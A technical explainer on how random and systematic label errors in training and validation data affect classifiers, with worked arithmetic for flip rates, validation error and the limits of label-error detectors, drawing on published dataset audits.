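# Random and systematic label errors in training data: what each does to a model, and when each can be detected

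## Random flips, systematic errors and the error a dataset already has

In supervised learning, a model learns from examples that each come with an answer, called a label. A label might be the word "cat" attached to a photograph, the better of two chatbot replies, or a pass or fail for a piece of code. People supply many of these labels and software supplies the rest, and both make mistakes. How much these mistakes harm the model depends on how many labels are wrong, and at least as much on whether the errors follow a pattern.

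Suppose that 500 of 10,000 photographs of cats and dogs, or 5%, have the wrong label. That rate is realistic, since *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) gives roughly 5% as the estimate for real-world datasets. Suppose also that the errors are random flips, which are labels that change by chance, independently of everything about the example except, at most, its true class. Here every photograph had the same 5% chance of being mislabeled, so nothing in the pictures predicts which labels are wrong. Among photographs that resemble a given spaniel, about 95% are still labeled "dog", so "dog" remains the best guess, and a model trained on the collection ends up right about nearly every animal.

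Now suppose the annotators made no slips but worked from a bad instruction sheet. The collection includes 500 pugs, all labelled "cat", and every other label is right. This is a systematic error, meaning a wrong label that recurs whenever an example has some recognisable property. Anyone who knows the property can predict the error from the input. The share of wrong labels is still 5%, but among the pugs it is 100%, so a model that fits the data well will learn to label every pug "cat", including new ones.

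The usual test does not reveal this. Developers train a model on one part of their data, the training set, and test it on another part, the validation set. Validation error is the share of validation examples on which the model's prediction differs from the recorded label, whether or not that label is right. If the same annotators labelled both sets, both contain the same faults. The slips leave about 5% of the validation labels wrong, so a good model that predicts the correct labels has a validation error of about 5%. In the collection with the pugs, the model repeats the annotators' mistake, so its validation error is near zero even though it is the worse model. Cook and Klawa (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of AI*, report misleading evaluations of this sort from their own experiments with systematic errors in both sets.

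Getting the order right requires a clean set, meaning examples whose labels someone has checked independently of the original labelling process. In *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, Diochnos (2026) uses "risk" for error against the truth and "disagreement rate" for error against a source of labels that may be faulty. Validation error is a disagreement rate, though people often read it as risk. Better training methods cannot replace the clean set in general. In *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, Im and Grigas (2023) proved that when the error rate may vary with the input, learning from noisy labels is impossible without clean samples or strong assumptions about the data.

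For any batch of wrong labels, we can ask what they do to the model, what they do to the validation number, and whether anyone can find them one by one. A detector is a procedure that scores each label by how likely it is to be wrong. Many detectors train a model and flag the labels to which it gives a low probability. This works on the slips, because the model still predicts "dog" for a mislabelled spaniel, but it fails on the pugs, where the prediction matches the wrong label. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (Manoj, Aiyer and colleagues, 2026), a paper on mining numerical data from scientific papers, recommends classifying errors by the signature they leave as well as by their cause, because the signature determines which detector can catch them.

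### Three noise models

Experiments on wrong labels usually start with a good dataset and corrupt its labels on purpose. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (Islam, Kristiadi and Milani, 2026) defines the usual methods for doing this.

| Noise model | What the chance of a wrong label depends on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Nothing: every label runs the same risk, and every wrong class is equally likely | A slip of the finger |
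| Class-conditional | The true class only | Dogs become "cat" more often than "fish" |
| Instance-dependent | The input itself, and possibly the class too | Blurred photographs go wrong more often; every pug becomes "cat" |

Under class-conditional noise, a sharp photograph of a dog is as likely to be mislabeled as a blurred one. Müller and Markert (2019), in *Identifying Mislabeled Instances in Classification Datasets*, use big cats to distinguish this from noise that also depends on the input. Confusing lions with leopards is class-dependent noise, but if annotators mistake only large yellowish cats for lions, and never black ones, the noise depends on the input as well.

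Random flips cover the first two rows of the table. Instance-dependent noise is a wider category than systematic error. For example, if annotators mislabel a third of all blurred photographs, the error rate depends on the input, but nobody can predict which blurred photographs will be mislabeled. An error is systematic when the wrong label is the expected one for that kind of input.

Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022) show in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution in Feature Space* that with ten classes, an ideal classifier withstands uniform noise until 90% of the labels are wrong, because until then the right label is still the most common one for any given input. If every flip from a class lands on the same wrong class, the limit drops to 50%. They then trained a small neural network on artificial data, up to ten clusters of points in a plane, and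 flipped the labels of the points farthest from any class boundary, which are the most typical members of their class. Accuracy fell significantly with only 10% or 20% of the labels wrong. Wrong labels that are a small share of the whole dataset can still be the majority in one region, where the model then learns the wrong label.

Much of the theory excludes this case by assumption. One well-studied model, Massart noise, lets the error rate vary with the input but keeps it below one half everywhere, as Diochnos explains. The pugs violate that condition, so guarantees that depend on it do not apply to them. Diochnos also notes that when an earlier model supplies the labels for a later one, the earlier model's biases can naturally push the error rate above one half on some part of the data.

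There is good evidence that real labelling errors depend on the input. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Class-Conditional Assumption*, tested this on Clothing1M, a million pictures of clothes in 14 classes with unreliable labels. If the errors depended only on the true class, no network could predict them from the picture, and validation error could not fall below about 38%. They trained a network on half of the images and measured an error of 16% on the other half, so the network had evidently learned errors that recur in both halves. The 38% figure depends on an estimate of how often images from one class are labelled as another, but that estimate would have to be badly off to explain a gap of 22 points.

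The structure of the noise also affects how well remedies work. Islam and colleagues degraded images in controlled ways and had a pool of classifiers label them. For instance, they added specks to a handwritten 4 until its open top closed and it resembled a 9. Co-Teaching and DivideMix, two popular methods for training on noisy labels, failed on this data in ways they did not when unreliable labellers caused a similar level of noise.

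Authors use the word "systematic" for different things. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, describe the noise in common benchmarks as primarily systematic, while their method assumes that it depends only on the true class, as when a tiger is mislabeled "cheetah" more often than "CD player". *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) likewise traces class-dependent noise to systematic confusion between classes. Such noise may run in only one direction, with some cats labeled "dog" but no dogs labeled "cat". This report counts all of that as random flipping at unequal rates, since nothing in the picture predicts which tiger will get the wrong label. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) instead uses "systematic" for errors that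 stem from ambiguity in the task. The usage in this report is closest to that of *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026), where a systematic error is a consistent and predictable deviation from what the label should measure.

### What existing error consists of

Even before anyone flips labels in a real dataset, a classifier will disagree with some of them. The share of labels on which they disagree is the existing error, and it has three sources. Some inputs are ambiguous, such as a photograph of a desk, a keyboard and a computer mouse when only one label may count. Some labels are wrong. In other cases, the picture is clear and the label is right, but the model still gets it wrong. In all three cases the prediction differs from the recorded label, so we can't tell from the number of disagreements how many come from each source.

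*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) separated wrong labels from other causes of error in ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Other researchers had relabelled its 50,000 validation images by hand. Guo ran 66 classifiers on these images and examined the 1,892 that every classifier got wrong. Among those with a settled new annotation, 61% had a wrong label, 26% had a correct label but showed several labelled objects, and 11% were correctly labelled pictures of a single object. Images that every classifier gets wrong are extreme cases, however. ResNet-50, an ordinary network, misclassified about a quarter of all the images, and 28% of those had wrong labels, so for a single model most of the existing error came from ambiguity and from the model itself.

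*AQuA* (Goswami, Sanil and colleagues, 2023) lists several causes of wrong labels: careless crowdwork, lack of expertise, automatic labelling rules, flawed annotation guidelines, and definitions that change after labelling, as the medical definition of sepsis has. A slip by a tired worker is close to a random flip. A flawed guideline or an outdated definition affects every example of a kind, so it is likely to cause systematic error.

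### Separability

Whether a random flip stands out depends on the labels around it. If photographs are plotted as dots, with similar ones close together, the cats and dogs might form two well-separated clusters. A dog mislabelled "cat" would then stand out because the dots around it are all labelled "dog". If the clusters overlap, neighbouring dots in the overlap can correctly have different labels, so a flipped label there looks like the others.

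Separability is how far the input alone determines the label. In fully separable data, similar inputs never have different correct labels. Detectors depend on this, some of them explicitly. One described by Goswami and colleagues uses no trained model and compares each label with those of its nearest neighbours. It fails on the pugs labelled cat, even when the gap between cats and dogs is wide, because they form a tight clump at the edge of the dog cluster and every label inside the clump agrees with its neighbours. The sheet looks the same as that of a correct dataset in which some cats have flat faces.

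Müller and Markert measured the difference for random flips. They changed 3% of the labels in 29 datasets, trained a network on each, ranked the labels from least to most probable according to the network, and checked the first 1% of the ranking. Precision, the share of flagged labels that are wrong, was 1.00 on both MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and artificial clusters much like the dots above. It was 0.18 on a dataset of credit card customers, where picking at random would give 0.03. The task there is to predict whether a customer will default, using 23 facts about them. Two customers with almost identical files can have different outcomes without either label being wrong.

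Label errors between similar classes are also hard to detect. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, the detector's precision fell from 0.94 to 0.43 when Müller and Markert swapped labels only within groups of related classes. Their scoring probably understates the detector's precision slightly, because they assumed the original datasets had no errors and so counted any existing error it flagged as a false alarm.

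### How common existing error is

Northcutt and colleagues made the problem widely known with a 2021 audit of ten popular image, text and audio datasets. They used a detector to flag suspicious labels in the test data, then had five crowdworkers check each flagged label, or each of a sample where there were too many. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers supported it, and about half of the checked labels were wrong by this standard. Error rates averaged at least 3.3% and ranged from 0.15% for MNIST to 10.12% for QuickDraw, a collection of doodles. ImageNet's error rate was nearly 6%, or 2,916 images. The workers agreed on a single replacement label for only 1,428 of these. For the rest, they saw both candidate objects, saw neither, or reached no majority, so much of what the audit counts as error is ambiguity.

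Northcutt and colleagues also found something like the pug effect in real benchmarks. On the mislabelled images, larger networks matched the original wrong labels more often than smaller networks did, and matched the corrected labels less often. Correcting the test sets did not change the overall ranking of models, but on ImageNet a 6% rise in the prevalence of mislabelled images would have put ResNet-18 ahead of the larger ResNet-50.

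The 2021 audit's figure was a lower bound because the audit checked only the labels that the detector had flagged. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) asked trained annotators to check the entire ImageNet validation set, and found that about 12% of the labels were wrong, twice the earlier figure. A third of the images had several valid labels, and 3.8% showed nothing from any ImageNet class. Stricter definitions presumably explain part of the increase, but an audit that checks only the labels a model flags will also miss the errors that the model has learned.

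Error rates in other recent audits vary widely. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) reviewed test pages from a dataset of scanned office documents and found wrong or doubtful labels on 11.8% of them, about the same rate as in ImageNet. CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten easily distinguished classes, has an error rate of 0.8% by Guo's count, which takes the most common of about 50 human votes per image as the truth. *ATBench* (2026), a benchmark of 1,000 records of AI agents at work, has an even lower rate on its main label, "safe" or "unsafe". Five of its authors checked every record and changed that label in 5 cases. The same dataset can have far more errors for a different task. Finer labels on the ATBench records, such as the source of the risk, needed correction in 129 of the roughly 500 unsafe cases.

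Even careful relabelling leaves some doubt about which labels are correct. Guo compared two independent relabellings of ImageNet, which put the share of wrong labels at 11.1% and 15.7%. For 14% of the images, they disagree on whether the original label is right.

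## A worked example: how far 5% random flips move validation error

This example uses three datasets of cat and dog photographs, A, B and C, each with a trained classifier and 1,000 validation photographs. In A, the classifier's predictions match every recorded label, so the existing validation error is 0%. In B, they differ from the label on 100 photographs, or 10%, and in C on 300, or 30%.

Suppose a software bug now flips 5% of the validation labels at random, turning "cat" into "dog" and "dog" into "cat", while the classifiers stay the same. In A, all 50 flips hit labels that matched the prediction, so each flip creates an error and validation error rises to 5%. In B, about 45 of the 50 flips create errors in the same way. The other 5 hit labels that differed from the prediction. With only two classes, flipping such a label makes it match the prediction, which removes an error. That leaves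 100 + 45 − 5 = 140 errors. In C, more of the flips remove errors.

| Per 1,000 validation examples | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors before the flips | 0 | 100 | 300 |
| Errors that the flips create | 50 | 45 | 35 |
| Errors that the flips remove | 0 | 5 | 15 |
| Errors after the flips | 50 | 140 | 320 |
| Validation error after the flips | 5% | 14% | 32% |

The same steps give the general formula for an existing error R and a flip rate ρ. A share 1 − R of the labels match the prediction, and flipping a fraction ρ of them adds ρ(1 − R) to the error. The remaining share R already count as errors, and flipping a fraction ρ of them subtracts ρR.

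New error = R + ρ(1 − R) − ρR = R + ρ(1 − 2R)

All three datasets gained 50 wrong labels, but validation error rose by five points in A, four in B and two in C. If the error were already 50%, it would not rise at all, because the classifier's predictions would match the flipped labels as often as the original ones.

The new error alone is not enough to determine how much of it comes from flips. B's 14% could also come from a dataset with 14% existing error and no flips, or from A with 14% flips. Anyone who knows the flip rate ρ can solve the formula for the existing error R, as *Mitigating Memorization of Noisy Labels via Regularization between Representations* (2021) does in a proof: R = (new error − ρ) / (1 − 2ρ). For B, this gives (0.14 − 0.05) / 0.9, or 10%. Wrongly assuming a flip rate of 10% would give 5% instead.

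On average, random flips do not change which model has the lowest validation error. The new error is R multiplied by 1 − 2ρ, plus a constant, so errors of 10% and 12% become 14% and 15.8%, in the same order. Toner and Storkey (2024) use this in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* to decide when to stop training. They track accuracy on a noisy validation set and stop when it begins to fall. Their theory supports the method only for uniform flips, but in their experiments it also worked with other kinds of noise.

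### More than two classes

With more classes, flipping the label of an example that already counts as an error usually leaves it an error. Suppose there are ten classes, the recorded label is "dog" and the classifier predicts "cat". A uniform flip changes "dog" to "cat" only one time in nine. With K classes, flips therefore remove ρR/(K − 1) of the errors, instead of the ρR they remove with two classes.

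New error = R + ρ(1 − R) − ρR/(K − 1) = R + ρ(1 − RK/(K − 1))

Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017) derived a more general version in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*. It holds for any loss function (a way of scoring a prediction against a label) whose values over all possible labels add up to the same constant for every prediction. Counting errors has this property because any predicted class is wrong under exactly K − 1 of the K possible labels.

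The factor K/(K − 1) is 2 with two classes, 1.11 with ten and 1.001 with a thousand, so the damping is strongest with two classes. With C's existing error of 30%, 5% flips raise validation error by 2 points with two classes, 3.3 points with ten and 3.5 points with a thousand. The rise stays below 5 points even with a thousand classes because 30% of the flips fall on examples already counted as errors, which can't be counted again.

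The formula also explains the 90% limit that Oyen and colleagues found for ten classes. At that flip rate, all ten labels are equally likely whatever the picture shows. Every classifier then has a validation error of 90%, so the labels can't be used to tell a good classifier from a bad one.

A published noise rate can mean either the share of labels changed or the share redrawn at random. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) describes replacing some labels with a class drawn at random from all K, including the original class. Redrawing 5% of labels changes only 2.5% of them with two classes, and 4.5% with ten. In A, validation error would rise to 2.5% instead of 5%.

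### How many validation examples it takes to see the shift

The figures of 5%, 14% and 32% are averages. A real validation set is a sample, so its error varies by chance, which can hide a small rise. Suppose a developer knows the existing error exactly and wants to know whether a new validation set contains 5% flips.

In A, a single error is enough to reveal the flips, because there would be no errors without them. The chance that n labels include no flip is 0.95ⁿ, which drops below 5% at n = 59, so about 60 examples give a 95% chance of seeing at least one error.

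In B and C, the developer has to tell a raised error from an ordinary fluctuation. A common standard is 5% significance, meaning that the test gives a false alarm for 5% of sets without flips, and 80% power, meaning that it detects real flips 80% of the time. With p₀ as the known error and p₁ as the error after the flips, a two-sided test needs roughly this many examples:

n = [1.96 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

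- For B: (1.96 × 0.300 + 0.84 × 0.347)² / 0.04² ≈ 480
- For C: (1.96 × 0.458 + 0.84 × 0.466)² / 0.02² ≈ 4,200

Detecting the flips in C takes almost nine times as many examples as in B. The shift in C is half as large, which alone quadruples the number, and an error near 30% also varies more from sample to sample than one near 10%. With the original 1,000 examples, the test would detect the flips in C only about 28% of the time.

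Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels*, calculated that, with 99% probability, accuracy measured on 1,000 noisy validation examples exceeds the model's real accuracy on labels of that kind by at most 4.8 points. They consider this bound tight enough for choosing between models, and it may well be when the models differ a lot. But 4.8 points is more than the entire shift in B or C.

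Developers rarely know the existing error exactly. If they have to estimate it from a second, unflipped sample of the same size, B needs about 1,000 examples in each sample and C about 8,400. These sizes assume that nothing else has changed. A new camera or a different mix of breeds could easily move the error by two points, so 5% flips in a dataset like C are nearly impossible to detect from validation error. Recognising the individual flipped labels is a separate problem, which depends on the labels around them.

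### Flips in the training labels

Now suppose the bug flips 5% of the training labels instead and leaves the validation labels alone. Validation error will change only if the flips change what the model predicts.

Consider all the photographs of one kind, such as small, fluffy animals seen from behind, and let η be the share of them labelled "dog". After the flips, the "dog" labels consist of the original ones that survived, (1 − ρ)η, and the "cat" labels that turned into "dog", ρ(1 − η). Together these make (1 − 2ρ)η + ρ, the form in which *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (2015) gives the result. Subtracting one half shows what happens to the majority:

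New share − ½ = (1 − 2ρ)(η − ½)

As long as ρ is below one half, the factor 1 − 2ρ is positive, so the more common label stays more common. With 5% flips, a share of 100% becomes 95%, 70% becomes 68%, and 52% becomes 51.8%. A model that has enough data and predicts the more common label for each kind of photograph makes the same predictions as before. Its validation error stays at 0% in A, 10% in B and 30% in C.

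One simple classifier averages all the training inputs, counting dogs as positive and cats as negative, and classifies a new photograph by the direction of that average. *Sparse Robust Classification via the Kernel Mean* (2015) shows that random flips at rate ρ multiply the average by 1 − 2ρ. This shortens the average without changing its direction, so the predictions stay the same.

The flips still shrink the majority's lead to 90% of its former size, which makes it harder to detect in a limited sample. When the original lead is small, detecting one 0.9 times as large takes 1/0.9², or about 1.23, times as many labels. So 10,000 labels with 5% flips are about as informative as 8,100 unflipped ones. At a flip rate of 25%, the lead is halved and detecting it takes four times as many labels. At 45%, it takes a hundred times as many.

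Van Rooyen and Williamson (2015), in *Learning in the Presence of Corruption*, proved a minimum for how much random label flips must hurt any learning algorithm. A standard result gives a lower limit on the error that remains after training on n clean examples. When a fraction ρ of the labels are flipped, that limit rises to the one for (1 − 2ρ)n clean examples, so 5% flips are equivalent to losing at least a tenth of the data. This minimum loss is lower than the polling estimate because it has to cover easy cases as well as close calls. In both calculations, more data can make up for the flips.

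A is an easy case because all labels for one kind of photograph agree before the flips, so a few similar examples are enough to outvote a wrong one. A model that copies a single label is wrong 5% of the time. A model that takes the majority of three labels is wrong 0.7% of the time, and one that takes the majority of five is wrong 0.1% of the time.

When two sources flip labels, their effects on the lead multiply. Suppose tired annotators flip 5% of the labels and the software bug then flips 5% at random. Together they leave 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of the lead, the same as a single flip rate of 9.5%. The combined rate is below 10% because a few labels flip twice and end up correct. In general, flip rates of ρ₁ and ρ₂ leave (1 − 2ρ₁)(1 − 2ρ₂) of the lead. Van Rooyen and Williamson prove that for corruption of any kind, their measure of the remaining signal is at most the product of the separate values.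 For two-class flips, it is exactly the product.

The formula for validation error is the same rule in another form, since 1 − 2 × (new error) = (1 − 2R)(1 − 2ρ). For B this is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, which again gives 14%. Existing error affects the validation number as an earlier round of flips would. The factor also applies beyond photographs, and *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) derives it for models that grade each step of a solution as right or wrong.

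### Where the arithmetic stops working

The validation formula assumes that flips are independent of whether the classifier was right. If all 50 flips in B were on photographs where the prediction and the label already disagreed, validation error would fall from 10% to 5%. If none were, it would rise to 15%. People probably make more slips on difficult photographs, where classifiers also do badly, so real slips may move validation error even less than the formula predicts.

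Both calculations also assume that flips are equally common in both directions. Suppose annotators label 10% of dogs as cats and never make the opposite mistake. If half the animals are dogs, the overall flip rate is still 5%, but a kind of photograph that was labelled "dog" 52% of the time is now labelled "dog" 46.8% of the time, and the model's prediction changes from "dog" to "cat". This happens wherever the original share was between 50% and 55.6%. A has no such photographs, but C may have many.

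*Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise* (Poyiadzi, Twomey and colleagues, 2021) presents a test for unequal flip rates between classes. The test needs inputs for which an expert cannot say which class is more likely. If the flip rates are equal, a model trained on the labels should still give these inputs a probability near 50%, so a clear departure from 50% is evidence of unequal rates. Such inputs are hard to find, and the test relies on logistic regression, a simple type of model.

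The flip rate can also vary from one photograph to the next. Ghosh and colleagues proved that in a separable dataset such as A, the best classifier stays the best as long as the flip rate is below one half for every photograph. The guarantee is weaker when even the best classifier makes some errors. If no classifier can get below 10% error on B, and some photographs have a flip rate as high as 20%, then the classifier with the lowest error on the flipped labels could have an error of up to 0.10/(1 − 2 × 0.2), or about 17%, on the original ones.

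Training flips are harmless only with enough data. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric* illustrates this with a toy problem that has eight possible inputs and a 25% flip rate. With four training examples, half of the inputs are missing from the training data, and the model can only guess at them. With eight examples, one for each input, the model fits every label, including the flipped ones, so it is right 75% of the time. With 32 examples, each input has several labels and the majority is correct, so the best classifier is right about every input even though it matches only 75% of its training labels.

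Large neural networks can break this rule, because they can memorise wrong labels even when similar examples contradict them. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding and Utilizing Deep Neural Networks Trained with Noisy Labels*, found that networks that fit all their training labels make mistakes on new inputs at about the rate of the flips in training. In A, such a network would have a 5% error on correct validation labels. If 5% of the validation labels are also randomly flipped, the prediction agrees with the label when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of the time. The validation error is then 9.5%, compared with 5% for a model that does not memorise. Experiments with heavier noise show that how much real networks memorise depends on their training.

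### The same 5% as a systematic error

Now we undo the flips in A and return to the pugs, which make up 5% of the photographs and are all labelled "cat" in both the training set and the validation set. The validation set again has 50 wrong labels, so the formula gives an error of 5%. But the actual validation error is 0%, because the model learns to label pugs as cats.

The formula fails because it assumes a fixed classifier, and these labels change the classifier. Toner and Storkey call noise "class-preserving" if it leaves the most likely label unchanged for every input. This error changes the most likely label for some inputs, so it is not class-preserving.

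| 5% wrong labels in A, in both training and validation data | Error on the recorded validation labels | Error on a clean set |
|---|---|---|
| Random flips, not memorised | 5% | 0% |
| Random flips, fully memorised | 9.5% | 5% |
| Every pug labelled "cat" | 0% | 5% |

A small clean set would make the model's mistake visible. If someone independently checks 59 photographs chosen at random, there is a 95% chance that at least one is a pug. Rarer subgroups need larger clean sets. If pugs made up only 0.5% of the photographs, someone would have to check about 600 for the same chance. A bigger validation set from the same annotators would not help, because the model would still appear to make no errors, even on a million of their labels.

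Cook and Klawa found in their experiments that validation accuracy stayed high even with 25% of the labels wrong. They work in the labelling business and give few details about the data or the errors, so the result is weak evidence by itself, but it matches what the arithmetic predicts for errors that a model can learn.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, calculate how much error is unavoidable without a clean set. They measure how much of the original evidence for the right label survives at each input. With random flips in a two-class dataset, this "relative signal strength" is 1 − 2ρ everywhere. For the pugs it is zero, because their labels give the wrong class. Zhu and colleagues prove that where the signal is this weak, no learning method can guarantee an error below a certain minimum. For 5% of the data and two classes, the minimum is 2.5%, which is the error of a model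 that guesses at random on the pugs instead of using their labels. A model that fits the labels as given gets 5%. They conclude that ignoring the noise is close to the best anyone can do without outside information.

A model can repeat a labelling rule only if it can recognise the inputs the rule applies to. Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, divided the CIFAR-10 photographs into animals and objects and then labelled 30% of the cats "object", which made 3% of all the labels wrong. They trained a network until it fit every label. It then classified roughly 30% of new cats as objects and did much better on other animals, although the labels did not identify which animals were cats. A simpler network that could not tell cats from dogs did not show this pattern, and neither did the original network when they stopped training early.

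Stopping early could help there because 70% of the cats still had the right label, so "animal" remained the better guess. If every cat had been labelled "object", as with the pugs, the wrong label would have been the better guess from the start.

Errors like the pugs occur in real datasets too. CoNLL is a widely used collection of text in which annotators marked the names of people, places and organisations. They often labelled sports teams as places, according to *Influence Functions for Sequence Tagging Models* (2022), perhaps because many teams are named after cities. Once someone notices a model making this mistake, they can search the training data for the same pattern. CoNLL also contains apparently random errors, and the paper says it is less clear how to reduce the model's mistakes in that case.

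In *AlleNoise*, Rączkowska, Osowska-Kurczab and colleagues (2024) compared random flips with real mistakes at the same error rate. They collected about 500,000 product titles in 5,692 categories from Allegro, an online marketplace. Of these titles, 15% were in the wrong category. In one typical mistake, a ceiling dome was listed as a pendant lamp. They trained the same text classifier on several versions of the labels and tested it on correct ones.

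| Training labels | Accuracy on correct test labels |
|---|---|
| All correct | 74.9% |
| 15% uniform flips | 72.0% |
| 15% flips towards categories that the classifier tends to confuse | 70.8% |
| 15% real mistakes | 63.7% |

The real mistakes lowered accuracy by 11 points, nearly four times as much as uniform flips. Flipping labels to more plausible wrong categories accounts for only about one point of the gap. Most of the rest probably comes from which products are mislabeled, since the real mistakes depend on the product and cluster in a few categories. Not all of these mistakes are systematic like the pug errors, but in those categories it is much harder for the correct labels to outweigh the wrong ones. The team also tried nine methods designed for training on noisy labels. Several helped with the artificial flips, but none noticeably improved accuracy when the training data contained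 the real mistakes.

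## The same example, label by label: when a flip can be recognised

Someone who hears about the software bug will want to find and correct the flipped labels. A short calculation shows how many they can find in each dataset and how many false alarms to expect.

Assume for now that all the existing error in B and C comes from ambiguity, and that the photographs within each are equally ambiguous. Let q be the chance that an unflipped label is the more likely class for its photograph. The classifier always predicts the more likely class, so the existing error is 1 − q, and q is 1 in A, 0.9 in B and 0.7 in C. No classifier can have a lower error on the unflipped labels. This limit is called the Bayes error, and *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025) interprets it as the average uncertainty of the labels.

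### The chance that an unexpected label is a flip

Call a label unexpected if it names the less likely class. After the flips, a label can be unexpected for two reasons. The bug may have flipped a label that named the more likely class, which has probability ρq. Or the label named the less likely class from the start and the bug left it alone, which has probability (1 − ρ)(1 − q). Bayes' rule divides the probability of a flip by the sum of the two:

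Chance that an unexpected label is a flip = ρq / (ρq + (1 − ρ)(1 − q))

| Per 10,000 labels, with 5% flips | A (q = 1) | B (q = 0.9) | C (q = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpected labels | 500 | 1,400 | 3,200 |
| Flips among them | 500 | 450 | 350 |
| Original labels among them | 0 | 950 | 2,850 |
| Chance that an unexpected label is a flip | 100% | 32% | 11% |
| Flips that now look normal | 0 | 50 | 150 |

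In A, reversing every unexpected label repairs the dataset completely. In B, it would undo 450 flips but also overwrite 950 original labels. In C, it would overwrite about eight original labels for every flip it undid.

An unexpected label is more likely than not to be a flip only if 1 − q is smaller than ρ, meaning that flips are more common than ambiguity. This makes detectors look better in experiments that flip a large share of the labels. With 20% flips, the chance that an unexpected label is a flip rises to 69% in B and 37% in C. With 1% flips, it is only 8% and 2%.

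These percentages are the highest precision a detector can achieve, even with every probability known exactly. The bug flips labels at random, so being unexpected is the only sign that a label in B was flipped. A detector that flags only half of the 1,400 unexpected labels will find about half of the 450 flips, and its precision stays at 32%. *Adaptive Label Error Detection* (2026) uses the best possible test for choosing between two known distributions, which is the ratio of the input's likelihood under the alternative label to its likelihood under the recorded one. If cats and dogs are equally common, this ratio is 9 for every unexpected label in B and 2.3 for every one in C, so no threshold can separate the flips from the rest. A backup of the old labels would show which ones had changed, but a second annotator would not help, because another opinion about an ambiguous photograph is no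 evidence of whether the bug changed the first label.

Real detectors have to estimate the probabilities, which is hard. *Practical estimation* describes a case in which an earlier method's estimate of the lowest possible error was higher than the error an actual network had achieved. Detectors that compare each example's label with its neighbours' labels have a related problem. *Detecting Corrupted Labels Without Training a Model to Predict* (Zhu, Dong and Liu, 2022) explains that neighbours may belong to different classes because the inputs are ambiguous or because the features used to measure similarity are poor.

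With more than two classes, the ceiling also depends on which labels the flips produce. Suppose B had ten classes but was still ambiguous only between cats and dogs. Eight out of nine uniform flips would then produce a label such as "truck", which no unflipped photograph of a cat or dog has, so a detector could be certain that those labels were flips. The rest would swap "cat" and "dog", and an unexpected "cat" or "dog" would have only a 5% chance of being a flip. That helps explain why Müller and Markert's detector did so much worse when they swapped labels only within groups of related classes.

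### The same amount of error in a different place

Now suppose all of B's ambiguity is in one fifth of the photographs, perhaps those taken in the dark. For these, q is 0.5, so both labels are equally likely. For the other four fifths, q is 1. The existing error is still 10%, because the classifier is wrong on half of the dark photographs.

Of the 500 flips in 10,000 labels, 400 fall on clear photographs and each create an error. The other 100 fall on dark photographs, where they remove as many errors as they create. Validation error rises from 10% to 14%, as before.

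| B, per 10,000 labels after 5% flips | Ambiguity spread evenly | Ambiguity in one fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Validation error | 14% | 14% |
| Labels that differ from the prediction | 1,400 | 1,400 |
| Flips among them | 450 | 450 |
| Flips that a detector can find without a false alarm | 0 | 400 |

A detector that flags every disagreement still has a precision of 32%. One that also uses the certainty of each prediction can skip the dark photographs and flag only the 400 unexpected labels on clear ones. All 400 are flips, so its precision is 100%, and its recall is 80%. Nobody can pick out the remaining 100 flips, because every label on a dark photograph has the same 5% chance of being a flip, whether it is "cat" or "dog".

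If C's 30% error also came entirely from coin tosses, 60% of the photographs would be coin tosses, and a detector could find the 200 flips in the other 40%. The recognisable flips match the rise in validation error: 400 flips and four points in B, 200 flips and two points in C. They match because flips on coin-toss photographs cancel out, so only those on clear photographs add to the error.

The amount of existing error therefore determines how validation error responds to flips, and the location of that error determines how many flips anyone can recognise. In real data, errors seem to cluster. *Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data* (2025) corrupted labels ten times with each of several methods and counted how often each example was mislabelled. Uniform flips were spread evenly across examples. Errors from a language model repeatedly fell on the same examples, and classifiers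 tended to be less certain about those examples. This clustering makes random flips easier to recognise in the rest of the data, but it makes the clustered errors harder to tell from ambiguity.

### Two goals: any wrong label, or only the new flips

So far, a flagged label has counted as a false alarm if the bug did not change it. That is right when the goal is to find the labels the bug changed. But suppose the goal is to find any wrong label, and the 1,000 existing errors in B are labels that are simply wrong. The detector flags the same 1,400 labels, but the 950 old mistakes among them now count as hits, as the 450 new flips already did, so its precision rises from 32% to 100%. The 50 flips it does not flag no longer count as misses, because each one reversed an old mistake and made the label correct.

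Some of a model's existing errors are usually on images whose original labels were wrong. In Guo's study of ImageNet, 28% of the images that an ordinary network misclassified had wrong labels. If the same share of the 950 original labels flagged in B were wrong, about half of the 1,400 flags would be on wrong labels.

Ambiguity also makes it unclear what counts as a wrong label. *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* (2024) defines a mislabelled example as one whose label differs from the input's single correct label, but adds that a general definition is hard to give when an input could belong to two classes. Even for such an input, the question of whether the bug flipped its label has a definite answer.

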